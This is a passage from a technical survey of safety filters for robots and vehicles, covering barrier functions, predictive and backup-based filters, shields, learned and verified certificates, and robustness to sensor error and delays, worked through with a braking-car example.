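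The cause is the function *b*, not the solver. The rule behind *b* allows a speed of 6 m/s at 3 m from the obstacle, where the car needs 3.6 m to stop, so the states with positive *b* do not form an invariant set for a car with these brakes. Hobbs and colleagues explain that if a set is invariant under commands within the actuator limits, there is always some α for which the program has a solution. Finding a large invariant set is therefore the main difficulty of the method, as it is for switching filters. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller in case the solver fails. A gust or a patch of gravel can also push the system slightly out of the set, and for the car, the inequality then requires more braking than the brakes can provide.

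Sum-of-squares programming can automate part of the search for *h* by looking for a polynomial of a chosen degree that provably satisfies the barrier condition. Engineers have used it to build filters for lane keeping and adaptive cruise control. It generally requires the equations of motion to be polynomials too, which excludes many real machines. Hess and colleagues add that hand-made barrier functions are typically conservative and rarely come close to the maximal safe set.

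### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter avoids the search for a large invariant set. It needs only a small one, the terminal set, and at each step it looks for a plan that leads there. For the braking car, Hess and colleagues use the states in which the car has not passed the obstacle and is standing still or moving away from it. They divide time into steps of 0.05 s and let the filter plan *N* = 30 steps ahead. It solves this problem every time it acts:

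minimise (*a*₀ − *a*ₙₒₘ)² over all plans *a*₀, …, *a*₂₉ such that

- the plan starts from the current position and speed and follows the car's equations of motion,
- no planned acceleration exceeds 5 m/s² in either direction,
- the car never passes the obstacle (*x*ᵢ ≤ 0 at every step),
- at the end it is no longer approaching (*v*₃₀ ≤ 0).

The quantity to minimise includes only the first command, and the filter sends only that command to the car. The other 29 show that a safe continuation exists. If a safe plan can start with the nominal command, the filter passes that command unchanged.

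In the usual run from −8 m at 6 m/s, the car coasts to −3.8 m. Another full step of coasting would leave it 3.5 m from the obstacle, too close to stop, so the filter commands mild braking of about 1.6 m/s² for one step and full braking after that. The result is almost the same as with the switching filter, but this filter does not require computing the maximal safe set.

The guarantee depends on recursive feasibility, which means that if the problem has a solution now, it will have one at every later step. Suppose the filter has found a plan that ends with the car at rest. After the car carries out the first command, the remaining 29 commands, followed by one to stay at rest, form a valid plan for the next step. This works because the terminal set is invariant: a car at rest can stay at rest. Without that property, a plan could end in a state from which a crash one step later was inevitable,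 and the filter would detect this too late to prevent it.

The horizon limits the speeds the filter can handle. Over a horizon of 30 steps of 0.05 s, or 1.5 s, braking at 5 m/s² can reduce the car's speed by at most 7.5 m/s. A car at 8 m/s needs 1.6 s to stop, so the filter finds no valid plan even if the obstacle is 100 m away. Engineers can lengthen the horizon, which requires more computation, or find a larger terminal set. As the horizon grows, a plan exists from more of the states in the maximal safe set.

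This simple form of recursive feasibility assumes that the car ends up exactly where the plan predicted. If disturbances push the car off that path, the rest of the plan may no longer be valid. Robust versions tighten the constraints so that the planned trajectory stays far enough from the obstacle to allow for these errors.

Computation is the other weak point. Schoellig and colleagues note that the optimization problem is a quadratic program only if the equations of motion and the constraints are linear. Otherwise it is a nonconvex program over the whole horizon, and it is hard to guarantee that the solver will finish on time or find a solution when one exists. If no new plan arrives, the system can follow the last valid plan into the terminal set.

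Some applications require more than avoiding failure. A lane-keeping filter that only enforced the lane boundaries would let a car weave from one edge to the other. Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters*, therefore limit how far the planned trajectory strays from a reference, such as a path from a higher-level planner. The total penalty for deviations along the plan must stay below a bound, which they lower at each step by at least a fixed fraction of the current step's penalty. They prove that the system then converges to the reference whatever the nominal controller proposes. The constraint leaves the nominal controller less freedom, and they suggest that engineers who only want to collect driving data may prefer to omit it.

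### Filters that simulate one backup manoeuvre

A filter needs less computation if it simulates one fixed backup policy, such as full braking or a change to an empty lane, instead of searching over all possible plans. As with predictive filters, the manoeuvre must end in a terminal set where the backup policy can keep the system safe indefinitely. For vehicles that can stop, the obvious terminal set is standstill. A fixed-wing aircraft can use a circle that it can fly safely for as long as necessary, and a spacecraft can use a set of safe orbits.

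Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compare three filters that use such a manoeuvre.

Model predictive shielding simulates one control step under the nominal controller, followed by the backup manoeuvre. If the simulated trajectory avoids the failure set and reaches the terminal set, the filter applies the nominal command. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over. Hobbs and colleagues describe nearly the same procedure as a form of Simplex.

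A backup control barrier function uses the simulated manoeuvre to construct *h*. The value of *h* at a state is the smallest safety margin along the backup trajectory from that state. If the braking car's backup policy is full braking, the smallest margin is the distance left when the car stops, so this gives the same *h* as the algebra. A backup policy that braked at only 2.5 m/s² would give the smaller safe set −*x* − *v*²/5 ≥ 0. The filter then solves a quadratic program as before, so it usually sends a compromise rather than the backup's own command. However, it has to compute how each point of the future trajectory depends on the current state, which requires a smooth backup policy. It also checks only a finite number of points along the trajectory, though Hobbs and colleagues mention that engineers can tighten the constraints at those points to cover the gaps.

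The gatekeeper filter runs the same simulation as model predictive shielding but tries many switching times. It looks for the longest time the nominal controller can run before the backup manoeuvre has to begin. If that time is longer than zero, the filter passes the nominal command.

For the car approaching a stationary obstacle, the extra search gains nothing, because if the car can still stop after coasting for a second, it can also stop after coasting for less. The search helps when the backup manoeuvre is unavailable now but will be available later. On a highway, for example, a vehicle in the next lane may block the planned lane change while the car's own lane is clear. A filter that requires an escape within one step then overrides a nominal controller that was doing nothing dangerous. Kim and colleagues regard this as an underappreciated weakness of this whole family of filters, which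 decide whether to override the nominal controller based on whether the backup could take over.

Gatekeeper provably accepts the nominal command in every state where model predictive shielding accepts it. It also accepts the command wherever backup barrier functions leave it unchanged, except possibly at the edge of that region. Two simulations indicate how much this can matter. In one, a robot has to travel along a narrow hallway while a faster obstacle, as wide as the hallway, repeatedly sweeps through it. The only refuge on the way is a pocket in the side wall. In the other, a car drives along a five-lane highway.

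| Filter | Hallway: time under the nominal controller | Hallway: goal reached | Hallway: average computation | Highway: time under the nominal controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier function | 28.8% | No | 10.3 ms | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 1.3 ms | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 10.9 ms (1.3 ms in parallel) | 100% |

All three filters keep the robot safe. With the first two, the robot retreats to the pocket whenever the obstacle approaches and never gets through. With gatekeeper, it hides once, waits for the obstacle to pass, and then drives to the goal.

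These figures are averages over five simulated runs per scenario, and the conditions favour long predictions. In the hallway, gatekeeper predicts up to 10 seconds ahead under the nominal controller and a further 12 under the backup policy. A simulator can predict an obstacle's motion that far ahead, but a real car could not predict other drivers' motion with nearly as much certainty. The filter must also simulate the nominal controller during its search. This is easy for the simple tracking controllers in the study but much harder for a neural network that steers from camera images, because the filter would have to predict the images as well. If engineers shorten the search or make it coarser, gatekeeper behaves almost like model predictive shielding.

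### Shielding for discrete models

Engineers can model some systems, exactly or approximately, with a finite number of states and commands. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner on a map divided into squares. A computer can then work out in advance exactly which commands are safe in each state of the model. Reinforcement learning researchers call a filter built this way a shield, though they also use the word more loosely for any mechanism that overrides a learned policy.

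Suppose the braking car moves in whole cells at a speed of 0 to 3 cells per step. At each step it can keep its speed or change it by one, and then it moves. The program starts with all states in which the car has not hit the obstacle and removes those from which every command leads to a crash. At speed 3, the car still moves two cells if it brakes, so the program removes the states at that speed with fewer than two free cells. It also removes the state at speed 2 with no free cells.

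In the next round, the program removes states from which every command leads to a crash or to a state it has already removed. This eliminates speed 3 with two free cells, since braking would leave the car at speed 2 with none. Another round removes nothing, so the program stops. The remaining states form the model's maximal safe set, and the shield is a table of the commands that keep the car inside it. For example, a car at speed 2 with four free cells may brake or keep its speed, but may not accelerate.

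This result is exact within the model, and looking up a command takes almost no time. For a real car, the engineers must also show that the model includes everything the car could do from any point within a cell. Large cells make the shield cautious because the model has to allow for many outcomes, but shrinking them multiplies the number of states, as grids do in reachability analysis.

A filter that replaces commands during training also affects what the policy learns. Phan and colleagues trained controllers to balance a simulated pendulum upright, using two standard learning algorithms for a million steps each. In one version, a backup controller replaced every unrecoverable command, and the learning algorithm recorded the replacement as if the policy had chosen it. In the other, the algorithm recorded the policy's own command with a large penalty, and the backup controller ended the attempt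 safely. In tests from 1,000 random starting states, policies from the first version issued an unrecoverable command in every run, while those from the second never did. A policy trained behind a filter therefore need not depend on it, if the training signal penalises each command that the filter rejects.

### What each method leaves to certify

Hobbs and colleagues simulated four filters on a vehicle much like the braking car. They tested switching and barrier filters, each in one version with an explicit safe set and another with a simulated backup manoeuvre. All four allowed similar regions of operation, though the barrier filters were slightly more conservative because of α. The filters differed more in what engineers had to supply beforehand. Those with an explicit set need a large invariant set, while those that simulate a manoeuvre need a good backup controller and a terminal set.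 Hess and colleagues warn that certifying an invariant set can take as much effort as validating the control function that the filter supervises.

| Method | Model required | Computation at each step | Main source of conservatism | What engineers must certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | One-step prediction, plus a full model to verify the backup in advance | One prediction and a test of set membership | Size of the recoverable region | Backup controller, its recoverable region and the decision module |
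| Black-box Simplex | Accurate over the whole command sequence and its safe end | Simulation or reachability check of one sequence | Weak backup plans and checks that run out of time | The decision module's check and the first stored sequence |
| Control barrier function | Rate of change linear in the command, for a quadratic program | One small quadratic program | Choice of *h* and α | That some command within the actuator limits always satisfies the inequality |
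| Predictive safety filter | Accurate over the planning horizon | Optimisation over the whole horizon | Short horizon or small terminal set | Terminal set and its controller, constraint margins, and what happens if the solver fails |
| Backup barrier function | Differentiable, with a smooth backup policy | One simulation with derivatives, then a quadratic program | Quality of the backup policy, and α | Invariance of the terminal set under the backup policy, and coverage between checked points |
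| Model predictive shielding | Accurate over one nominal step and the backup manoeuvre | One simulation | Backup must be available after one step | Invariance of the terminal set under the backup policy, and the simulation |
| gatekeeper | As for model predictive shielding, plus a prediction of the nominal controller's behaviour | One simulation for each switching time | Quality of the backup policy and length of the search | As for model predictive shielding, over a longer prediction |
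| Shield for a discrete model | Finite, and covering everything the real system can do | Table look-up | Coarseness of the model | The match between model and system, and the computed table |

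## What guarantee remains when the filter is learned from data?

Engineers increasingly learn parts of the filter itself from data when a machine has no accurate equations of motion or has too many state variables to compute a safe set on a grid.

Data can enter the filter through the dynamics model, which predicts the next state, or through the certificate, the function (*h* or *V* in the earlier examples) that separates safe states from unsafe ones. It can also set the threshold at which the filter intervenes. The guarantees differ in each case, and so does the meaning of "probability".

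### A learned dynamics model

Gaussian processes are a common choice for learning dynamics because they predict a range as well as a value. Engineers specify what dynamics they expect before seeing data, how similar the dynamics should be at neighbouring states (the kernel), and how noisy the measurements are. Each measurement then narrows the predicted range near the measured state.

Suppose the engineers of the braking car do not know how strong its brakes are, so they record full stops from various speeds. The Gaussian process might predict a deceleration of 4.9 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s². A filter that relies on only 4 m/s², three standard deviations below the prediction, has the safe set *x* ≤ −*v*²/(2·4), the same as for the weaker brakes earlier. In effect, the filter adds the model's uncertainty to the disturbance bound. The standard deviation is larger at speeds with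 few recorded stops, so the filter brakes earlier at those speeds.

A band of three standard deviations contains the true deceleration at a single speed about 99.7% of the time. But a car stopping from 6 m/s passes through every lower speed, and the band has to contain the true deceleration at all of them. Engineers therefore need a wider band that contains the whole deceleration function with probability 1 − δ. If it does contain the function, the worst-case argument applies as before and the car stays safe for all time. The probability does not shrink with each step the filter takes, because every step depends on the same band containing the same function.

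The probability here is over the functions that the engineers considered plausible beforehand and over the noise in the data. Schoellig and colleagues list the assumptions as a Gaussian prior and independent, identically distributed noise. Stops recorded one after another while the brakes heat up would violate the second. Schoellig and colleagues also note that a related method, Bayesian linear regression, becomes overconfident if engineers choose the wrong basis functions. A badly chosen kernel can cause the same overconfidence. If engineers choose a kernel suited to grip that changes smoothly along the road, the predicted range will be far too narrow at an oil patch.

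A deliberately pessimistic guess at a parameter is no substitute for a range that contains the true value. Sahin and colleagues simulated a learned filter that takes the road's friction coefficient as an input. The true coefficient was 0.92, and when the filter assumed that value, it kept the car in its corridor in all 30 runs. The car left the corridor in 43% of runs when the assumed value was 0.20 too high, and in 40% when it was 0.20 too low. Commands that suit a slippery road can take a car out of its corridor when the tyres grip better than expected. Another version of the filter used the worst case over a band of ±10% around the true value. It had no violations and drove slightly more slowly, at 12.7 instead of 13.1 m/s on unfamiliar tracks.

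### A learned certificate

The exact value function satisfies a known equation at every state. DeepReach, the best-known method for learning this function, samples random states, measures how far a neural network is from satisfying the equation at each one, and adjusts the network to reduce this error, called the residual.

Some residual always remains, and the resulting errors in the value can have either sign (Jang and Xiao, 2026, *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*). A value that is too low makes the filter reject a harmless command, while a value that is too high can make it accept a state from which a crash is inevitable. Reducing the residual further does not solve this. Jang and Xiao prove that, in problems without disturbances, a function that satisfies the equation at almost every state lies at or above the true value,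 so any remaining error is on the unsafe side.

Their own method therefore penalises only residuals of the dangerous sign, while rewarding the network for predicting as large a safe set as possible. In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) also treat the two signs differently, training the network to keep the residual on the safe side by a margin. They prove that a network which keeps this margin everywhere never classifies an unsafe state as safe, even if the dynamics model is wrong by up to that margin.

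Givens and colleagues also prove a correction for networks that don't meet this target. If the dangerous part of the residual is at most δ at every state, the filter is safe over a horizon of *T* seconds when it treats only states with a learned value above δ*T* as safe. For the braking car, suppose δ is 0.1 m/s and *T* is 2 s, long enough to stop from 10 m/s. The filter then has to treat every state with a learned clearance of 0.2 m or less as unsafe.

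The condition must hold at every state, but training visits only a finite number of them, so δ is only a probabilistic estimate, as Givens and colleagues acknowledge. Jang and Xiao likewise aim for conservative errors in training but do not claim that the trained network achieves them. Any firm guarantee has to come from a separate check after training.

### Proving a certificate at every state

The check on a neural barrier function must establish that the function is negative at every failure state and that, wherever it is not negative, some command within the actuator limits satisfies the barrier inequality. Many earlier tools gave this problem to a solver that searches for a counterexample and, if it finds none, proves that none exists. Such solvers become very slow as networks grow.

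Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, use a faster check:

1. Divide the state space into small regions (triangles, if there are two state variables).
2. In each region, compute linear upper and lower bounds on the network, its gradient and the equations of motion.
3. If the conditions hold even for the worst values within the bounds, the region passes. If they fail even for the best values, the region contains a counterexample.
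4. If neither is the case, split the region along its longest edge and repeat.

They compared their method with the solver dReal on identical networks. For two networks with two layers of 64 units, their method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds. On two harder cases, their method finished in 25 and 145 seconds, but dReal ran out of time. Their slowest case took 36 minutes and required more than three million regions.

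A successful check of this kind involves no probability and covers every state in the chosen region, including those that no test would reach. However, it is a proof about the equations of motion that the engineers supplied, and in these tests the equations contain no disturbance.

A failed check is useful too, because the counterexamples show where the network needs more training. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches for states a learned value function wrongly accepts as safe, then retrains the network on them. On all their benchmarks, this enlarged the region they could certify and made certification faster.

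### Checking a certificate by random sampling

When a system is too large for an exhaustive check, engineers can test states at random. In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) draw *N* independent states from the set that the network classifies as safe. They simulate the system from each state under the learned backup controller and count the failures.

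Suppose there are none. If more than a fraction ε of the claimed set were unsafe, the chance of *N* clean samples would be below (1 − ε)ᴺ. To make this chance at most β, engineers need

(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β, or *N* ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶, the right-hand side is 13,808.6. If 13,809 samples produce no failures, engineers can therefore claim with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶ that at most 0.1% of the set is unsafe. Here ε limits how much of the set is unsafe, and β is the risk that the claim is wrong because the sample was unrepresentative.

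The number of samples does not depend on the size of the network or the number of state variables, which makes the method attractive. Raising the confidence takes relatively few extra samples. Lin and Bansal use β = 10⁻¹⁶, which takes about 36,800 samples at the same ε. Reducing ε takes many more, since a limit of one in a million requires 13.8 million samples even at the original confidence.

The theorem also allows for failures in the sample. With one failure, the same claim needs about 16,700 samples. This tolerance helps because learned value functions usually have a few large errors, and a set that excludes all of them could be very small. In a simulation of three cars avoiding one another, with nine state variables, accepting some failures lowered the assured safe fraction from 99.999% to 99.974% but enlarged the assured set by almost half.

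In *Reachability Barrier Networks*, Kim, Sharpless and colleagues (2025) applied a correction of this kind to a similar three-car problem, using three million simulated runs. They compared their learned barrier function with an earlier type of neural barrier function, which classified an unsafe starting state as safe in 28 to 31% of test runs. Their own function made this error in 0.8 to 2.2% of runs before the correction and in none after it. In exchange, the corrected function classified a safe starting state as unsafe in 7 to 16% of runs.

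"Certified" can refer to either kind of check. In *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026), for example, it means that a state is safe with probability at least 1 − ε. Its extension to disturbances also assumes a known limit on how far they can push the vehicle off course.

### Why the sampling bound is not a failure rate

A violation probability of 0.001 describes sampled states and should not be read as a failure rate in operation. Suppose a learned certificate for the braking car has a single flaw: at speeds between 5.95 and 6.05 m/s, it lets the car get as close as 3.3 m to the obstacle, although the brakes need about 3.6 m to stop it. The engineers sample evenly over speeds up to 10 m/s and distances up to 50 m.

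The flaw covers about 0.006% of the claimed safe set, well under the limit of 0.1%. A test with 13,809 samples has a 41% chance of missing it. But if the nominal controller always approaches at 6 m/s, the car enters the flawed region every time. The filter brakes at 3.3 m, and the car hits the obstacle at 1.7 m/s. With the same certificate, the car would never collide if the nominal controller always approached at 5 m/s.

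To convert the bound into failures per hour, engineers would have to know how often the car enters the wrongly passed states. This depends on the roads and on the nominal controller, which may keep pushing the car towards the edge of the safe set. Engineers could sample states from recorded drives instead of sampling evenly, but the result would then apply only to the nominal controller used in those drives, and they would have to repeat the test after retraining it. Successive states in a drive also depend on one another, whereas the bound requires independent samples.

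The test runs also take place in a simulator, so any errors in the model affect the bound. Lin and Bansal do not include worst-case disturbances in their runs and leave them to future work.

### Adjusting the threshold while the system runs

The methods above check a certificate before the system goes into service, and conformal methods can also correct it during operation. Conformal prediction uses a predictor's past errors to put a range around its next prediction. The standard version assumes that the order of the data carries no information, which is false for the successive states of a vehicle during a drive. An adaptive version drops this assumption and adjusts the range after every step.

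Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, use the adaptive version to set a filter's threshold and call the result Adaptive Conformal Filtering. Their filter has a learned function that estimates how safe a proposed command is. An ordinary filter of this type compares the estimate with a fixed threshold. Theirs repeats these operations:

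1. After each step, it uses the new observation to compute how much too optimistic the last estimate was.
2. It chooses a margin that covers all but a fraction αₜ of the errors recorded so far.
3. It passes the next nominal command only if the estimate exceeds the basic threshold by at least this margin. Otherwise it switches to a learned backup controller.
4. It updates the fraction by the rule αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ), where errₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded its margin and 0 if it did not.

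Here α is the error rate the engineers will accept, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, the values in the first experiment, each error beyond the margin lowers αₜ by 0.04, which makes the filter more cautious. Each step without such an error raises αₜ by 0.01. The increases and decreases balance when one step in five has an error beyond the margin. If αₜ starts at 0.2, the error rate over 1,000 steps can be at most 21.7%.

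This result holds without any assumption about how the observations are distributed, even if conditions change during the run. But it covers a much weaker event than a collision. An error occurs when the learned safety value is lower than the filter allowed for, and the theorem does not connect that value to real safety. Huriot and colleagues call this "a soft safety guarantee rather than a hard safety guarantee", and they do not certify the backup controller. For a filter that acts ten times a second, α = 0.2 permits an average of two errors per second, and the theorem does not prevent errors from clustering in the seconds before a crash.

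In the first experiment, a simulated car steered towards a goal past two obstacles, and the filter received only overhead images. The nominal controller ignored the obstacles. The table gives the average number of steps per run, out of roughly 600, at which the learned safety value was below the required level.

| Driving conditions | No filter | Fixed threshold | Adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
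| Same as in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Random changes in speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Random changes in steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

The adaptive filter used the backup controller for 22 to 26 steps per run, compared with 10 to 18 for the fixed threshold. The second experiment was a harder driving task from Safety Gymnasium, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps for each setting. The average number of violations fell from 287 without a filter to 140 with the fixed threshold and 20 to 54 with the adaptive filter, depending on α. Both filters also reduced the number of goals the car reached, from 5.9 per run without a filter to about one.

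The adaptive threshold consistently improves on a fixed one, but the learned value function being tested also defines what counts as a violation. The published results do not include collision counts, so it is unclear how many crashes the adaptive threshold prevented.

### Is a certificate easier to check than a controller?

Learned filters handle systems that exact methods cannot, such as the nine-variable car problem or a quadrotor with 13 state variables. The objection is that the doubts about learned controllers, which filters are supposed to address, also apply to a filter that is itself a neural network. Jang and Xiao observe that dangerous errors concentrate in configurations that the training data rarely covers, such as crowded groups of obstacles. A learned controller is likely to be weak in the same places, so the filter may fail when the controller needs it.

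People usually argue, with good reason, that a certificate is easier to check than a controller. Nobody can write a complete specification of good driving, but a barrier function only has to satisfy two conditions, which a program can test at a single state without simulating the future. A certificate also usually takes a few physical quantities as input, while a controller may take camera images.

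The results so far support the reply mainly for small systems. Vertovec and colleagues prove their certificates completely, but one of their harder benchmarks, a pole balanced on a moving cart, has only four state variables, which a grid can also handle. For larger systems, the evidence comes mostly from samples. Jang and Xiao could not compute the true safe set of a quadrotor with ten state variables, so they compared their network with a partial set found by trying about a thousand command sequences from each state.

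Sampling a certificate is still much easier than testing a controller on the road, because engineers can start a simulation at the edge of the safe set instead of driving until a near-collision happens. But the result is statistical evidence from a simulator, and engineers could collect the same kind of evidence about the controller itself. The advantage is even smaller for certificates that take images as input, because an exhaustive check needs equations for how the input changes over time, and camera images have none.

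A more promising approach is to learn only the parts of the filter whose errors cannot cause a collision. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, start from a valid barrier function and train a neural network to choose how fast *h* may decrease. For the braking car, the network would replace the fixed slope of 2 in α(*h*) = 2*h*. Whatever slope it chooses, the filter still does not allow *h* to decrease at the boundary, so a poor choice can make the car brake too early or too abruptly but cannot let it leave the safe set. The proof assumes a valid barrier function and at least one permitted command in every state, so engineers still have to find and verify that function by other means.

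## What happens when the sensors, the model or the timing are wrong?

Every guarantee described so far depends on assumptions about the brakes, the sensors and the computer. If one is false, the proof is still correct but no longer applies to the car. Hess and colleagues, for instance, assume in their braking example that the filter has the exact position and speed, but acknowledge that sensor noise and temporary occlusions make this an idealisation in real systems.

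### The braking car under false assumptions

The switching filter applies full braking when the car, moving at 6 m/s, is 3.6 m from the obstacle. The car stops in time only if the measured position is correct and the brakes respond at once and decelerate the car at 5 m/s². If the brakes start to act with *s* metres left and decelerate the car at *a* m/s², it reaches the obstacle at √(6² − 2*as*) m/s.

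| What is wrong | Distance left when the brakes take hold | Actual braking | Speed at the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.6 m | 5 m/s² | 0 m/s |
| Weak brakes | 3.6 m | 4 m/s² | 2.7 m/s |
| Delay of 0.1 s | 3.0 m | 5 m/s² | 2.4 m/s |
| Position wrong by 0.5 m | 3.1 m | 5 m/s² | 2.2 m/s |
| All three | 2.5 m | 4 m/s² | 4.0 m/s |

In the case of the position error, the filter's own data show a perfect stop in progress until the moment of impact.

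A filter that covers all three errors has to add them up. It must brake when the measured distance falls to

*v*²/(2·4) + 0.1*v* + 0.5,

which is 4.5 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 5.6 m at 6 m/s. Starting from 8 m, the car may now coast for 2.4 m instead of 4.4 m. If nothing is wrong and the filter holds the brakes, the car stops 2 m short of the obstacle. The cost rises with speed: at 12 m/s, the filter has to brake at 19.7 m instead of 14.4 m.

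### Wider disturbance bounds

Weak brakes require a wider disturbance bound, as in the earlier filter designed for braking of 4 to 5 m/s². *Event-Driven Safe Control of a Black-Box Balancing Wheel with Friction-Gated Actuation* (2026) applies this approach to a vehicle whose braking is hard to predict. Before operation, the method simulates stops from a grid of starting conditions, each with the extreme values of two uncertain model parameters, and stores the stopping distances in a table. During operation, the vehicle may keep driving only if the whole predicted braking path stays in the safe set, with an extra margin for heading drift. That margin covers two standard deviations, so the guarantee allows a failure probability of up to 4.6% per braking event.

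Choosing the bound is difficult. A filter can compare predicted with measured motion and raise an alarm when they differ too much, but it can't detect the car's weak brakes until the car brakes, which may be too late. Engineers therefore need evidence about the brakes in advance.

### Allowing for measurement error in the barrier condition

For a control barrier function, the simplest correction subtracts the worst effect of the measurement error. With α(*h*) = 2*h*, the braking car's condition was d*h*/d*t* + 2*h* ≥ 0. If the position may be wrong by 0.5 m, the true clearance may be 0.5 m less than the calculated clearance *ĥ*. The condition becomes

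d*h*/d*t* + 2*ĥ* − 1 ≥ 0.

At 6 m/s, braking now starts at a measured distance of 7.1 m instead of 6.6 m. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) introduced conditions of this kind and showed how to bound a learned perception model's error from the density of its training data. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) combined these conditions with backup manoeuvres and tested them on a Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera.

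The corrected condition can be impossible to satisfy even when the original can be satisfied. Suppose the car's true clearance is 0.2 m and the measurement error changes from +0.5 m to −0.5 m. The calculated clearance drops from 0.7 m to −0.3 m, and the condition then requires more than full braking, although the car can still stop in time.

*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) divides the existing methods into two groups. Point-based methods check the condition at the estimated state and subtract a margin, as above, but they tend to permit collisions as the error grows. Set-based methods look for one command that satisfies the condition at every state the error allows. They do badly when an obstacle is straight ahead and the robot may be slightly to the left or right of it, because the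 two cases call for steering in opposite directions.

Their own method compromises by splitting the rate of change of *h* into a part that does not depend on the command and a part that the command causes. The filter takes the worst case over all possible states for the first part but uses only the estimated state for the second, so it can commit to a direction. The remaining risk is that the command works less well at the true state than at the estimated one. After choosing a command, the filter can calculate the largest such shortfall. If the condition holds by at least that margin, the command is provably safe for every possible state. In a second version, a neural network supplies the margin, which makes the filter faster and less cautious but removes the formal guarantee.

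A simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables flew past an obstacle 1,000 times with each filter. The table gives results for the higher of two error levels.

| Filter | Collisions | Ran out of time | Computation per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard barrier function | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| Point-based, with adaptive margin | 15.7% | 0% | 0.54 ms |
| Set-based | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
| Their method | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
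| Their method, with learned margin | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

They also tested the learned version on a four-legged robot that navigated past two obstacles by estimating its own movement. The robot underestimated the distance it had travelled by up to 18%, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 cm. It avoided collisions in 7 of 10 trials with the standard barrier function and in all 10 with the learned margin. Ten trials without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of about 25%. The researchers also set the error bound to cover the drift they had measured and the bias they had added, whereas in normal operation someone has to establish the bound without knowing the error. A fixed bound would not work for this robot, because an 18% error exceeds half a metre after less than 3 m of travel.

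### Filters over sets and beliefs

Hsu and colleagues describe a more general approach, in which the filter uses an information state instead of a single estimate. The information state is either the set of all states compatible with the measurements so far or a probability distribution over those states, called a belief. In the worst-case version, a set counts as a failure if any state in it is a failure.

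Suppose the car is 5 to 6 m from the obstacle and moving at 5.5 to 6.5 m/s. After 0.1 s of coasting, it is 4.35 to 5.45 m away. A new measurement of 5.1 m, accurate to within 0.5 m, rules out anything below 4.6 m. The filter must allow for the worst remaining case, a distance of 4.6 m at 6.5 m/s, from which the car needs 4.2 m to stop. Another 0.1 s of coasting could leave only 3.95 m, so the filter brakes now. A better sensor would narrow the range of possible distances and let the car coast for longer.

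The same idea applies to places the sensors cannot see. Hsu and colleagues prove that a robot in an unmapped, static environment stays safe if its filter passes only commands that leave the robot able to stop within space it has already found to be free. If a bend limits the car's view to 5 m of road, the car must not exceed 7.1 m/s. Moving objects are harder, because something may come out of the hidden area. Many methods then assume that the robot will learn nothing new on the way, which makes it more cautious than necessary. Zhang and Fisac instead check whether the robot will detect any hidden road user while it can still avoid a collision.

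The proof for unmapped environments assumes that the perception software never reports occupied space as free. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, replace this assumption with a statistical bound for software that draws boxes around obstacles:

1. They collect about 400 environments that resemble those where the robot will work, with the true positions of all obstacles.
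2. In each environment, they find how much the boxes must grow to cover every obstacle from every sampled viewpoint.
3. They choose an enlargement that is sufficient in the required share of environments.

For a target of 85%, the boxes had to grow by 0.73 m on each side. A four-legged robot then crossed a room with 30 different arrangements of chairs and avoided collisions in 90% of them. It could still get through because it combined boxes from several viewpoints and treated only their overlap as occupied. When the calibration instead averaged the errors over viewpoints, the boxes grew by only 0.02 m, and the robot hit a chair in half of the trials.

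The guarantee applies to static obstacles and to environments like those in the calibration set. Stricter targets also need much more data. With the standard conformal formula, 400 environments cannot guarantee a failure rate below about one in 400, and guaranteeing one in a million would take about a million annotated environments.

### Delays and the time between updates

The barrier inequality applies at every instant, but a real filter holds each command for a short time before computing the next. If the braking car's filter checks only the current state, ten times a second, it may detect almost 0.1 s late that the car has reached the boundary, and the car covers another 0.6 m in that time. The Simplex architecture's one-step prediction avoids this.

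Engineers can correct barrier functions in a similar way, by requiring *h* to keep a small margin at each update that covers any decrease before the next one. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) proves that meeting such a condition only at the updates keeps the system safe at all times. The safe set may also need to change. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) points out that a backup controller that holds each command for a fixed time can keep the system safe only in a set calculated for that behaviour.

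A known delay does little harm. If the brakes always respond after exactly 0.1 s, the filter can predict where the car will be by then and brake at 4.2 m, and the car stops right at the obstacle. If the delay varies between zero and 0.1 s, the filter has to assume the longest delay, and the car may stop up to 0.6 m short. Slow computation has the same effect as a delay. The set-based quadrotor filter takes 45 ms, during which the car would travel 0.27 m.

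### What a filter can guarantee under partial observation

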